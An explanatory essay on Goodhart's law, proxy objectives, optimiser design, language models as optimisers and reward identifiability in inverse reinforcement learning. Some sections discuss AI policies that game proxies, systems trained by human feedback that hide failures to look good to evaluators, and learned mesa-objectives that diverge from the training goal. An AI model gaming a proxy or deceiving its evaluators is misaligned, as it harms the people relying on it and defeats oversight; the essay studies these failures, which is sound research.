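# Can capable optimisers infer an objective they only partly observe?

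## What does it mean to infer an objective that is only partly observed?

An optimiser is any process that searches for, or steers towards, outcomes that score well on some function. Examples include natural selection, a program that tunes the shape of an aircraft wing, and an AI system that plans its actions several steps ahead. People who set up an optimiser usually want more than they manage to write down. They give it a measurable stand-in, a sample of their judgements, or a short instruction to work from. How much of the rest it can infer matters in practice, because companies train AI systems on scores and judgements that cover only part of what they want.

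A system can optimise without understanding an objective. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. Examples include a ball rolling into a valley, a tree that keeps growing upwards after someone pulls off a piece of bark, and a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the valley floor. The robot copes with more disturbances because it can lift the ball over a barrier, and an engineer can redirect it with a small change to its memory. But the ball reaches the bottom without any representation of where it is going. So showing that a system optimises well does not show that it has worked out what anyone wanted.

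T is the true objective, meaning what the designer or principal (the person the optimiser works for) wants, and P is the proxy, the measurable stand-in that the optimiser receives. E = T − P is the part of T that P misses. Stuart Armstrong uses this setup in *All I know is Goodhart*, with a nail factory as his example. T counts true nails, P counts straight pieces of metal, and E becomes more and more negative as the factory turns the world's metal into straight pieces that are not nails. One reader objected that T may be accessible only through measurement. For example, learning what someone finds beautiful requires asking them, and their answer is another measurement, so nobody can compute E. This limits what anyone can check, but E can exist even if nobody can calculate it.

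In machine learning, the proxy is often reward, the number a learning system receives as feedback on its behaviour. Training adjusts the system's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, assigns the score. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes program graders as fast and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern, and human graders as the standard for quality but slow and expensive. It also reports a case in which the score understated the outcome. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, asked to book a flight in a test, found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although the customer got a better result. The airline might judge that result differently, because T is always some particular party's objective.

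### Goodhart's law and the prior

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true objective once someone optimises it strongly. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse when authorities used them for control. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes, Strathern gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two examples. If a regulator requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3% under an exact definition, accountants will arrange balance sheets to meet it, and the ratio becomes a poorer guide to a bank's stability. IBM once paid programmers per line of code, which weakened whatever connection the line count had with productivity.

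Armstrong distinguishes a weak sense of the law, in which maximising P merely differs from maximising T, from a strong sense, in which maximising P leaves T lower than some default policy would have. The strong sense does not always hold. If T and P follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation and only P is visible, picking the highest P is still the best way to get a high T, an observation Arbital credits to Scott Garrabrant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise cautions against concluding that every proxy turns harmful or that stronger optimisation always hurts the target.

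Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting for high P also selects for high noise in P, which happens with any inexact metric. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relation between P and T no longer holds, sometimes because someone fitted P on too few observations. In the causal variant, the intervention itself breaks the link, as when many windmills slow the wind that the planners had measured. In the adversarial variant, other agents exploit the metric for their own goals, as in the perhaps apocryphal story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

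Whether an optimiser can guard against any of this depends on its prior, meaning what it believes about the possible objectives before it sees the evidence. Armstrong considers an agent that knows P and assigns every gap E the same probability as −E. The gaps then average to zero, so expected T equals expected P under every policy, and the agent maximises the proxy as though no gap existed, even if it knows that proxies are imperfect. To expect harm from the proxy, the agent needs an asymmetric prior, which already assumes some knowledge of what people value. In the nail factory, the mirror image of wanting nails is the objective 2P − T, twice the metal minus the nails, which an agent that maximised P would serve very well. Nobody considers that objective a serious candidate, but only because everybody already knows something about why people make nails. *The reverse Goodhart problem* gives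 a less contrived case, in which someone who cares about total welfare uses the welfare of the worst off as a proxy and may find the true value rising faster than the proxy.

### Four ways to see only part of an objective

An optimiser may know the value of the objective only at the points it has tried. A chemist who has run a reaction at ten temperatures knows ten yields and has to guess the yield at an eleventh. The same difficulty appears in assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes these as a formal model in which a human and a machine share a reward whose parameter only the human observes. In the version that *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies, the machine learns each round what reward the two players' actions produced, but only the human, who knows the preference, can work out what other actions would have produced.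 The observations are accurate but sparse, and some optimisers estimate the missing values with a surrogate model, which is an estimate of the whole function.

A proxy that leaves terms out causes a different problem. IBM could have counted every line its programmers ever wrote and still have learned nothing about the parts of productivity that the count omits. The optimiser may know P at every point, but more data of the same kind does not change E.

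The evaluator may also see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns a reward from people's choices between pieces of behaviour. In its model, the person sees some observations, forms a belief about what took place, and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected total reward under that belief. Standard RLHF therefore favours policies whose behaviour looks good to the person. If an assistant fails out of sight and leaves no trace, an evaluator who assumes success when no failure is visible will reward the failure. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that is best by this feedback but not truly best must inflate its apparent performance, accept worse actual performance to make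 a good impression, or both. The proof assumes that evaluators choose in line with their beliefs, with some noise. Lang and colleagues think real people are less rational than that and that practical problems are likely to be at least as bad.

An evaluator can fail to notice something even when everything is in view. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) writes the log-odds of a person's choice between two answers as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value the person would find after careful thought, β is the attention they bring to it, and η collects habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first. When η is zero, an even split of votes can mean that the answers are about equally good (Δ near zero) or that one is much better in a way few people noticed (β near zero). Xing describes the first comparison as hard because close and the second as hard because hidden, but the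 usual statistical model treats both as close. Human votes on pairs of language models in Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, contain more cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) than sampling noise explains. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, though voters with different tastes could arguably produce them too.

Finally, the optimiser may have no stated goal, or none that covers the matter in question, and has to infer one from its surroundings. Shah and colleagues observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that when people have been acting in a place, its present state already reflects what they want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates this with a robot that can reach its destination by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. Since the carpet is still pristine, people have presumably been avoiding it on purpose, and the robot can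 infer that it should too, without having watched anyone. This inference assumes that people came this way often enough to have worn the carpet if they had been willing to walk on it.

### Searching, inferring and acting

Searching well means finding outcomes that score highly on a given function, and the method can be very simple. In best-of-n sampling, a system produces n attempts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, regardless of what the score stands for. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, an early model that answered questions by browsing the web, taking the best of 64 attempts beat a version trained by reinforcement learning.

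Inferring an objective means estimating T from the available evidence, which is a separate task from optimising for T. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) separates the two tasks in its formal set-up. A household robot receives an underspecified instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", and a few demonstrations of how people have behaved before. It first looks for the most probable preference given the demonstrations, the instruction and the present surroundings, and then for the most probable actions given that preference.

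The second of those steps connects inference to behaviour by design. A system that learns from a score has no such guaranteed connection, so it may have a good estimate of T and still choose whatever earns the score. Acting on the inferred objective rather than on the score is therefore closer to a disposition than to a skill, and a test of what a system can infer will not show whether the disposition is missing. An observer also cannot simply deduce the disposition from the training objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system does not satisfy even the objective it was trained on, which is at best a proxy for the true goal.

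### The maintenance reserve

The following example illustrates these distinctions. It is adapted, with different numbers, from one that a reader posted under Armstrong's essay. A manager tells an agent to raise output, x. Nobody mentions the maintenance reserve, y, which is currently 4 units. The agent may keep the reserve or sell it down to 0. Output and reserve draw on the same capacity, so x + y cannot exceed 12. The manager's true objective is T = x + 3y, but the instruction conveys only P = x, so the gap is E = 3y.

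| Stage | Output x | Reserve y | Proxy P | Gap E | True objective T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Capacity full | 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Half the reserve sold | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Reserve gone | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

From x = 2 to x = 8 the agent uses spare capacity. The reserve stays at 4 and the gap stays at 12, so the proxy and T both rise by one with each unit of output. Capacity is full at x = 8, and each further unit of output adds 1 to T but uses up a unit of reserve, which subtracts 3. By x = 11 T is back to its starting value, and at x = 12 it is lower, which makes this a case of Goodhart's law in Armstrong's strong sense. It is closest to the extremal variant in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, because the relation between P and T changes at a boundary that the earlier observations never reached. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 8 to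 12, so it doesn't show that T starts to fall after x = 8.

An agent which suspected that the reserve mattered could have stopped at 20, the highest value available. The evidence for the suspicion was within reach. Somebody had kept 4 units that they could have sold, which resembles the untrodden carpet, and the step after x = 8 was the first to use up something that was already there. The agent did not need to know that the manager weights the reserve at 3, because any weight above 1 makes the sale a loss. (How strong the suspicion must be before stopping is the better choice depends on a decision rule.)

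The suspicion does have to be about the reserve. As the reader who devised the original example pointed out, an agent can't work out when to stop from a general belief in Goodhart's law. If the capacity had been full at the start, the agent should not have started, and if it had been unlimited, the agent should never have stopped. If the reserve were worth less than output, the agent would have been right to sell all of it.

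If an agent maximises the proxy, being better at searching makes it reach x = 12 sooner, not stop at 20, and in a richer setting it also finds more things to sell. Arbital gives the general reason, which is that a wider search finds more places where the proxy overstates the true value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a formal version, in which a sufficiently capable maximiser of proxy reward does worse than a suitably constrained one.

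Greater skill at inference helps only if the agent is trying to infer the right thing. Arbital distinguishes what people truly value, the formal target that designers set, and the system's current estimate of that target. Learning brings the estimate closer to the target but does not close any gap between the target and what people value. If the target is "raise x", further learning gives the agent no reason to keep the reserve, whereas if it is "do what the manager wants", the same learning can lead it to discover the 4 units and what they are for. Even an agent that has worked out T = x + 3y exactly will still sell if its policy follows the score. Knowing that one agent is more capable than another is therefore not enough to predict whether it ends at 20 or at 12. We would also need to know what it was trying to infer and whether its policy follows the answer.

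## How much do different optimisers model the function they optimise?

An optimiser cannot work out anything about an option it has not tried without some model of the function it is optimising. Random search has no such model, while a planning system may be able to estimate the score of a plan that nobody has carried out. The function is usually the proxy P, so a better model of it improves predictions about untried options but does not by itself reveal the gap E.

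| Optimiser | How it picks the next option | What it keeps | What it can predict about untried options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Draws from a fixed distribution | The best option so far | Nothing |
| Evolution | Varies and recombines the survivors | The current population | Nothing explicit, though variants of good options are often good |
| Gradient descent | Takes a step in the direction of steepest improvement | The current point | The effect of small changes |
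| Estimation of distribution | Draws from a distribution fitted to the best options | That distribution | Where good options probably lie |
| Bayesian optimisation | Picks the option most worth testing | All results and a surrogate model | A score and an uncertainty for every option |
| Planner with a learned reward model | Searches through the predicted outcomes of plans | A model of the world and a model of the reward | A score for any plan it can simulate |
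| Language model | Reads the task and past results, then writes a proposal | Fixed weights and a written record | Whatever its training and the record support |

### Searching with little or no model

Random search draws every option from the same distribution, regardless of the results so far, and keeps the best one. If one option in a hundred is good enough, 100 draws have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including a good one. That chance does not depend on where the good options lie, so random search can neither benefit from patterns in the function nor be misled by them.

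An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, discards those with low scores, and makes new ones by altering or combining the rest. Natural selection works similarly, with survival and reproduction in place of a calculated score. Neither estimates how well a variant will do before producing it. The population is a record of what has worked, and making small changes to it relies on variants of good candidates often being good.

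*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on optimisation at several levels, uses the example of a business to explain why this kind of learning is slow. If the owner's only feedback is whether the business goes bankrupt, that single bit has to cover millions of decisions about staff, premises and advertising, and it doesn't identify which one ruined the company. If many companies try different things, good decisions will tend to cluster among the survivors. But the lessons accumulate only if successful companies can copy themselves reliably. The essay argues that they can't, and that this is why the best-run firms don't multiply and take over every industry.

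Gradient descent, the method behind most neural-network training, uses a small local model of the function, its slope at the current point. To maximise f, it moves from x to x + ηf′(x), where η sets the step size. For example, f(x) = −(x − 3)² peaks at x = 3, and at x = 1 its value is −4 and its slope is 4. A straight line through that point with that slope predicts −3.6 at x = 1.1, very close to the true value of −3.61, but it predicts 16 at x = 6, where the true value is −9. Plain gradient descent keeps only the current point and computes a new slope after each step. It also needs a slope, which a chemist who gets one yield per experiment does not have.

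Estimation-of-distribution algorithms keep a description of where good options tend to lie. Suppose a machine has ten switches. A simple algorithm of this type starts by turning each switch on with probability one half, tests 100 settings, keeps the best 20, and then changes each probability to the share of those 20 that had the switch on. The ten probabilities now summarise all the tests, but they cannot represent the fact that switch 3 helps only when switch 7 is also on. CMA-ES is a similar, widely used method for continuous problems. It stores the mean and spread of a bell-shaped search distribution, and a covariance matrix that captures how variables should change together. Neither algorithm predicts the score of a particular option.

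### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation predicts scores, and it suits problems where each test is slow or expensive. Its surrogate model gives every untried option a predicted mean score and a standard deviation, which expresses how uncertain the prediction is. As *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) describes, each new result updates the surrogate, and the optimiser then tests the option that maximises an acquisition function, a formula for how worthwhile a test would be.

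A common choice of surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of different options as jointly normal and assumes that similar options have correlated scores. Suppose a chemist expects a yield of 50% at any temperature, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the first run, at 60°C, yields 70%. If the model assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the yields at 60°C and 65°C, it predicts 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 68% at 65°C, and the standard deviation falls to about 4.4 points. If it assumes a correlation of 0.1 between the yields at 60°C and 100°C, it predicts 52% at 100°C, and the standard deviation stays at almost 10 points. The chemist has to choose how correlation falls with distance, or how to estimate it, and that choice determines how much one result changes the predictions at other temperatures.

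Expected improvement is a standard acquisition function. Let f* be the best value so far. An option improves on it by the amount by which its true value exceeds f*, or by zero if it is worse, because the optimiser can always keep what it already has. Averaging that improvement over the surrogate's normal distribution gives

EI = (m − f*)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − f*)/s,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. A higher mean raises EI, and so does greater uncertainty.

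Suppose f* = 10 and two options remain.

| Option | m | s | z | Chance of beating 10 | Average gain if it does | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 84% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| B | 9 | 3 | −0.33 | 37% | 2.1 | 0.76 |

An optimiser that chose the option with the highest predicted mean would test A. Expected improvement (EI) is higher for B, which probably won't beat the best result so far but could exceed it by a lot. Testing B also reveals more about the function. If B turns out to be worth 8, the surrogate lowers its estimates for similar options, and the optimiser tests A next, provided A is different enough from B that its estimate doesn't change. If B turns out to be worth 12, the EI of A drops to about 0.0002 and there is little reason to test it. Redko and colleagues give another acquisition function, m + κs, in which the designer uses κ to set the value of exploring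 directly. It selects B when κ is above 0.6 and A when κ is below.

Of the methods so far, this one comes closest to inferring an objective from partial observations, because it estimates unmeasured values and how uncertain those estimates are. But it estimates only the quantity the experimenter measures. If the chemist wants a safe product as well as a high yield but measures only yield, s describes the uncertainty about yield at untried temperatures and does not cover safety.

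### Planners and the error of a fitted function

A planner with a learned reward model uses two models. The first predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions. The second, which its designers fit to scores or human judgements, assigns a value to that outcome. The planner searches candidate plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted value. New experience updates the first model, and new judgements update the second. The planner can assign a value to a plan that leads to situations unlike any in its data, but that value may be badly wrong.

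What the planner maximises is neither T nor P. Suppose it fits a function F to P, choosing the best approximation from the family of functions it can represent, and then maximises F. The difference between what people want and what the planner maximises is

T − F = (T − P) + (P − F) = E + (P − F).

Fitting has added a second error to the gap, and this error can cause its own Goodhart effect, because a search for high F favours options that F overestimates. If 100 plans all have a proxy value of exactly 10, and F's estimate of each has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 12.5 on average. With 10,000 plans it will be about 13.9, but the proxy value of the chosen plan will still be 10.

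*Take Goodhart Seriously* divides a trained model's error into three parts, and the same division applies to a fitted F. Approximation error arises when the family of functions does not contain the right one. Estimation error arises because the data are finite and may be unrepresentative. For example, a vision model trained on natural photographs can learn to associate insects with foliage and then fail when they appear against other backgrounds. Optimisation error remains when training stops before finding the best function that the data support. Larger models and more data can reduce these errors, though in practice not to zero.

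Bayesian optimisation also relies on a fitted function, but it tests each option it picks, so the result for an overrated option corrects the fitted function. If a planner commits to a single plan, the error shows up only after the planner acts on that plan. In either case, measurements of P can reveal only the fitting error, P − F.

### When does modelling help?

Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem limits what any of these models can achieve. Any two search methods that never test the same option twice perform equally well when averaged, with equal weight, over every possible function from a finite set of options to a finite set of scores. In symbols, the sum over all functions f of Pr(d | f, n, a) does not depend on the search method a, where d is a sequence of n observed scores.

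A small case shows why. With three options that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. If the first option scores 1, four functions remain. The second option scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, and so does the third. The split would be the same if the first option had scored 0, so one result gives no information about the next. A method that searches near good results gains on functions where neighbouring options have similar scores and loses just as much on functions where they don't.

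The theorem gives every function equal weight, so it treats a function that jumps at random between neighbouring options as being as likely as a smooth one. Real problems are rarely like that, so the theorem does not imply that all optimisers are equally good in practice. But an optimiser can outperform others only if its assumptions fit the problem. Armstrong's argument about the gap has a similar structure, since an agent that considered E and −E equally likely had no reason to depart from the proxy.

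In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) show how much an agent's performance depends on whether its assumptions fit the function. They built three artificial functions of twelve variables, only four of which affected the score, and gave a language-model agent different hints. Without a hint, the agent averaged 0.685 on a scale where higher is better. With correct information about which variables mattered and how the function behaved locally, it reached 0.872. When the hint named the wrong variables, it scored 0.682, about the same as with no hint.

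### Language models as optimisers

A language model used as an optimiser generates its next proposal from a description of the task and a record of earlier attempts. Redko and colleagues contrast this with classical methods, which start with no information about the task and use each result to update their parameters. The language model's weights encode a lot of knowledge about subjects such as chemistry and programming, which can make its first guesses good. But the weights stay fixed during the run, so each result is added to the record without changing how the model processes it.

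Studies differ on how much past results influence a language model's proposals. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had language models choose experiments in genetics and molecular chemistry. Replacing the true outcomes with randomly shuffled ones made no difference to performance, which suggests the proposals came almost entirely from prior knowledge. Gaussian processes and simple linear methods did better than the language models. Redko and colleagues found that models do respond to results, but narrowly. They showed each model ten random points on a simple bowl-shaped function and asked for five more, and the next proposal was always closest to the best point so far. Prompting the models to act as Bayesian optimisers did not change this greedy behaviour, which resembles preferring A to B in the example above.

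Greedy search is sometimes enough. Redko and colleagues compared three language models with CMA-ES, giving the models 50 attempts at each problem without telling them what the function was. The language models won by an average of 82 to 18 on 100 artificial functions with many local optima. They lost 40 to 60 on problems based on physical systems, where the best solutions are isolated, and 13 to 35 on 48 standard test functions of five variables.

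*A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization (2025)* reports a comparison with a much larger budget of 1,608 evaluations per run, on four standard functions in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions. On average, CMA-ES closed at least 98% of the distance between the best starting point and the optimum at each number of dimensions. Random search closed between 86% and 91%, and none of the three language models beat it on average at any number of dimensions. But the models had to write raw numbers with their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, which is close to the least favourable way to use them. In a separate test where they only had to adjust the step size of a simple evolutionary algorithm, all three outperformed controllers trained for that task.

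In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic task, tuning the training of a small language model within 24 hours. They ran each method three times and measured the result in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Method | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Best method in which a language model proposed values for 14 hyperparameters within set ranges | 0.9862 |
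| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method that models where good settings lie | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and TPE is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment does not show which is better. Ferreira and colleagues argue that the smaller language models failed to keep track of what they had learned. Two methods built on a mid-sized model ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials despite having the full record, compared with 56% for random search and 11% for TPE. But a third method built on the same model ran out of memory in only 1% of trials and still did poorly, because it settled early on a narrow range of settings. In the combined method, the language model received CMA-ES's mean, step size and covariance matrix on 30% of trials, so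 it had a summary of the search that it did not have to construct.

The October 2026 results of Chen and colleagues are more favourable to language models. Their agent, built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could write and run code between proposals. It scored highest in four of five problem families, including hyperparameter tuning, and a classical method won in the fifth, database tuning. The same model did worse in all five families when it had to propose options directly. On one chip-layout problem, the agent built its own surrogate by fitting a linear model to the layouts it had tested, then used it to construct the next layout. GPT-6 Astra, tested on one problem from each family, beat a Gaussian-process method on all five, although only by 0.534 to 0.531 on chip layout.

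Some of this advantage may come from the scoring. Chen and colleagues give 70% of the weight to the average quality of the best option throughout the run, which rewards good early guesses, and they do not count the agent's computation between tests. Prior knowledge clearly contributed too, since hiding the names of the task and its variables lowered the average score on six practical problems from 0.595 to 0.465. Keeping the names and adding more detailed expert advice lowered it slightly, from 0.595 to 0.569. *SemanticOpt (2025)* also suggests that descriptions help. A language model fine-tuned on records of Bayesian optimisation had the best average among the methods compared when it received relevant information about the task.

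A task description is evidence of what somebody wants, and an optimiser that works only with numbers can't use it. Language models can, so they might be able to infer parts of T that P leaves out. These experiments can't show whether they do, because every method was scored on a function that the experimenters had already specified.

### Selection, control and searching in a map

An optimiser has more chances to correct its model if it can test options before committing to one. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* separates optimisers on this basis. A selection process, such as an algorithm that adjusts the weights of a neural network, can produce any option in its search space, get feedback on it and try another, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path through the world. Each action affects what it can do next, and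 it gets full feedback too late to use it. The agent that sold the maintenance reserve was a controller, because discovering afterwards that the reserve mattered would not have brought it back.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it has only one chance to play each move of a real game. But it chooses the move by comparing many possibilities internally, which is selection. Demski points out that this internal search can only be as good as the model it uses, while the outcome depends on the real world. A selection process may also need something like control to decide which option to test next when each test takes a lot of time or resources, as in Bayesian optimisation.

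Several readers questioned where the line between selection and control falls. Demski treats natural selection as selection, but one reader objected that it can only modify existing organisms, that a trait's value depends on what has evolved before, and that no final output matters more than the rest. Another proposed that any system that searches internally also steers the world towards a target. A third disagreed, because a system that searches using a false model of the world may fail to steer anything. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing the same system, and one of the researchers behind the theory of learned optimisers agreed.

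A related distinction is whether an optimiser searches the territory, meaning the world itself, or a map of it. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. They could compare the rocks one by one on a balance, which is a search in the territory. Or they could weigh all the rocks, record the results in a spreadsheet and search that. The search procedure might be identical in both cases. Making the spreadsheet takes extra work, but they can make it before they know the exact question and reuse it for others. Using the balance requires fewer assumptions, because the spreadsheet is only useful if the scale was accurate and the labels still match the rocks.

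Critics of this distinction reply that a map is also a physical object, so the information has only moved, and that most searches combine maps with direct observation, as when someone uses both a phone and their eyes to find an ice-cream stall. Another objection, which matters more for incomplete objectives, is that whoever makes a map must already have some idea of which properties will matter. A spreadsheet of rocks' weights doesn't help someone who turns out to want the most beautiful rock. Similarly, a planner whose model of the factory tracks output but not the maintenance reserve cannot represent the loss that the manager would care about, however many plans it compares.

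### Optimisers that training produces

A process that models very little can produce a system that models a great deal. Natural selection has no representation of the future, yet it produced human brains, which can predict and plan for events decades away. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems like this, in which a slow outer process trains a fast inner one. The inner process learns from far fewer examples but may be biased, and the outer process corrects it through real consequences such as death or bankruptcy. AI training has the same two levels, but its outer process usually responds to P. It can correct the inner system's mistakes about P, but not actions that harm T without lowering P.

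*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this situation. It calls the training process the base optimiser. Training may produce a system that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a system a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and calls that internal objective its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which only has to produce good scores during training.

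Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Training rewards it for reaching a door. An agent that learned to seek red things would earn the same reward as one that learned to seek doors, so training would not distinguish them. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent seeking doors would go to a door, and the other would navigate just as competently to a red object. Evolution is a rough analogy, though they warn against relying on it heavily. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but people pursue goals of their own and sometimes decide not to have children.

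In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues judged that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers and that the conditions that would produce them were poorly understood. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites later research in which neural networks developed internal models of the world and learned from examples in their input by running something like an optimisation algorithm. Neither ability shows that a network has a goal of its own.

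Demski argues that the definition of a mesa-optimiser is also too narrow to cover every worrying case. A missile might track its target using fixed formulas and no search, and a trained system of that kind could still push strongly towards the wrong outcome. One of the mesa-optimisation researchers replied that systems which search seem more likely to keep pursuing the same objective in unfamiliar situations, while others may stop working. The researcher had little confidence in this argument and acknowledged that the group had not found a good definition based on behaviour alone.

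The maintenance reserve shows how the two objectives could differ without anyone noticing. Suppose the factory has spare capacity throughout training, so the agent can raise output without touching the reserve. An agent that values only output and an agent that values output plus three times the reserve can then behave identically and earn the same score. Once capacity is full, the first sells the reserve and the second keeps it. The second agent does what the manager wants even though its objective differs from the one used in training. Further training on output after that point would reward selling the reserve and so push the agent towards valuing only output.

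## What can no optimiser recover, however capable?

An objective is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if unlimited data of that kind would single it out from its rivals. When two candidate objectives predict exactly the same data, more of that data cannot separate them, and neither can more intelligence. Bayes' rule shows why. For two candidates T₁ and T₂ and data D,

P(T₁ | D) / P(T₂ | D) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(D | T₁) / P(D | T₂)].

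If both candidates predict the data equally well, the last factor is 1, and the optimiser ends with the odds it started with. A more capable optimiser may reach this point with less data, start from a better prior, or find a different kind of evidence, but it can't extract information that the data do not contain.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) turns this idea into a general method. The paper treats a source of evidence as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data that reward function would eventually produce. A learner that observes f(R*), where R* is the true reward, can at best narrow the candidates down to the rewards R for which f(R) = f(R*). Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is used for. If all the remaining candidates lead to the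 same actions, the learner can safely pick any of them.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that best explains an agent's observed behaviour. Its central difficulty, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because any behaviour is optimal when all behaviour earns the same reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the most, but the data don't show that this choice is correct.

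A learner can rule out the constant reward if it assumes that people make mistakes of a particular kind. A Boltzmann-rational person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(βG), where G is the option's value and β measures how reliably they choose the better one. If the reward were constant, such a person would be equally likely to pick any option, so a consistent tendency to favour some options is evidence against it. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about maximum-entropy models, which assume a similar kind of noise.

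A person's mistakes also show how strong their preferences are. With β = 1, someone who picks A over B 73% of the time values A 1 unit more than B, and someone who picks it 88% of the time values it 2 units more. A person who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of their preferences. Skalse and colleagues therefore find that noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity than perfect ones, although the result requires unlimited data and noise of exactly the assumed form.

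Even then, different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a woman walking home can go through a park to a bakery or take the street. Reaching the bakery is worth 10 to her and taking the street is worth 6, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.9. She enters the park on the first step and reaches the bakery on the second, so the park route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and she takes it. Another reward function gives her 9 for entering the park and nothing for reaching the bakery. The park route is still worth 9, so an observer can't tell whether she likes the bakery or the park.

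The two rewards differ by potential shaping, a transformation that assigns a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ is 10 in the park and 0 elsewhere. Entering the park gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving it for the bakery loses 10. Shaping moves credit between the steps of a plan without changing which plan is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that expert behaviour in a single environment never removes this ambiguity, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to more general state and action sets.

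Skalse and colleagues work out what several other kinds of data leave open.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Rewards that the data cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfect optimiser | Any that make the same actions optimal |
| Choices with Boltzmann noise | Those that differ by shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average the same |
| Comparisons of whole episodes with Boltzmann noise | Those that differ by shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, or in steps that nobody can reach |
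| The exact total reward of every episode | The same, but with Φ = 0 at every starting point |

None of these ambiguities does any harm if the learner only has to find the best policy for the environment where it collected the data. But even perfect comparisons can be insufficient. If someone correctly ranks A above B above C, the learner can't infer from that ranking whether they would prefer B for certain or a coin flip between A and C.

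These results also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, as the woman in the example does. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so the same delay matters more when it is near. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that such agents' behaviour generally does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. So for people the ambiguity may matter even when the environment stays the same.

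### When the environment changes

Suppose the bakery closes and the park now leads to an empty street. Under the true reward, the park route is worth nothing, so the woman should take the street, which is worth 6. The rival reward gives the same advice if it follows the shaping formula in full, because moving from the park to the empty street then gives a reward of −10, and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. But nobody had made that move before, so the earlier data contain no evidence of its reward. A learner that assumed the reward was 0 would value the park route at 9 and wrongly send her through the park. Shaping is harmless in the new environment if the discount rate stays the same, but a wrong guess about the reward for a previously impossible step can lead to a worse choice.

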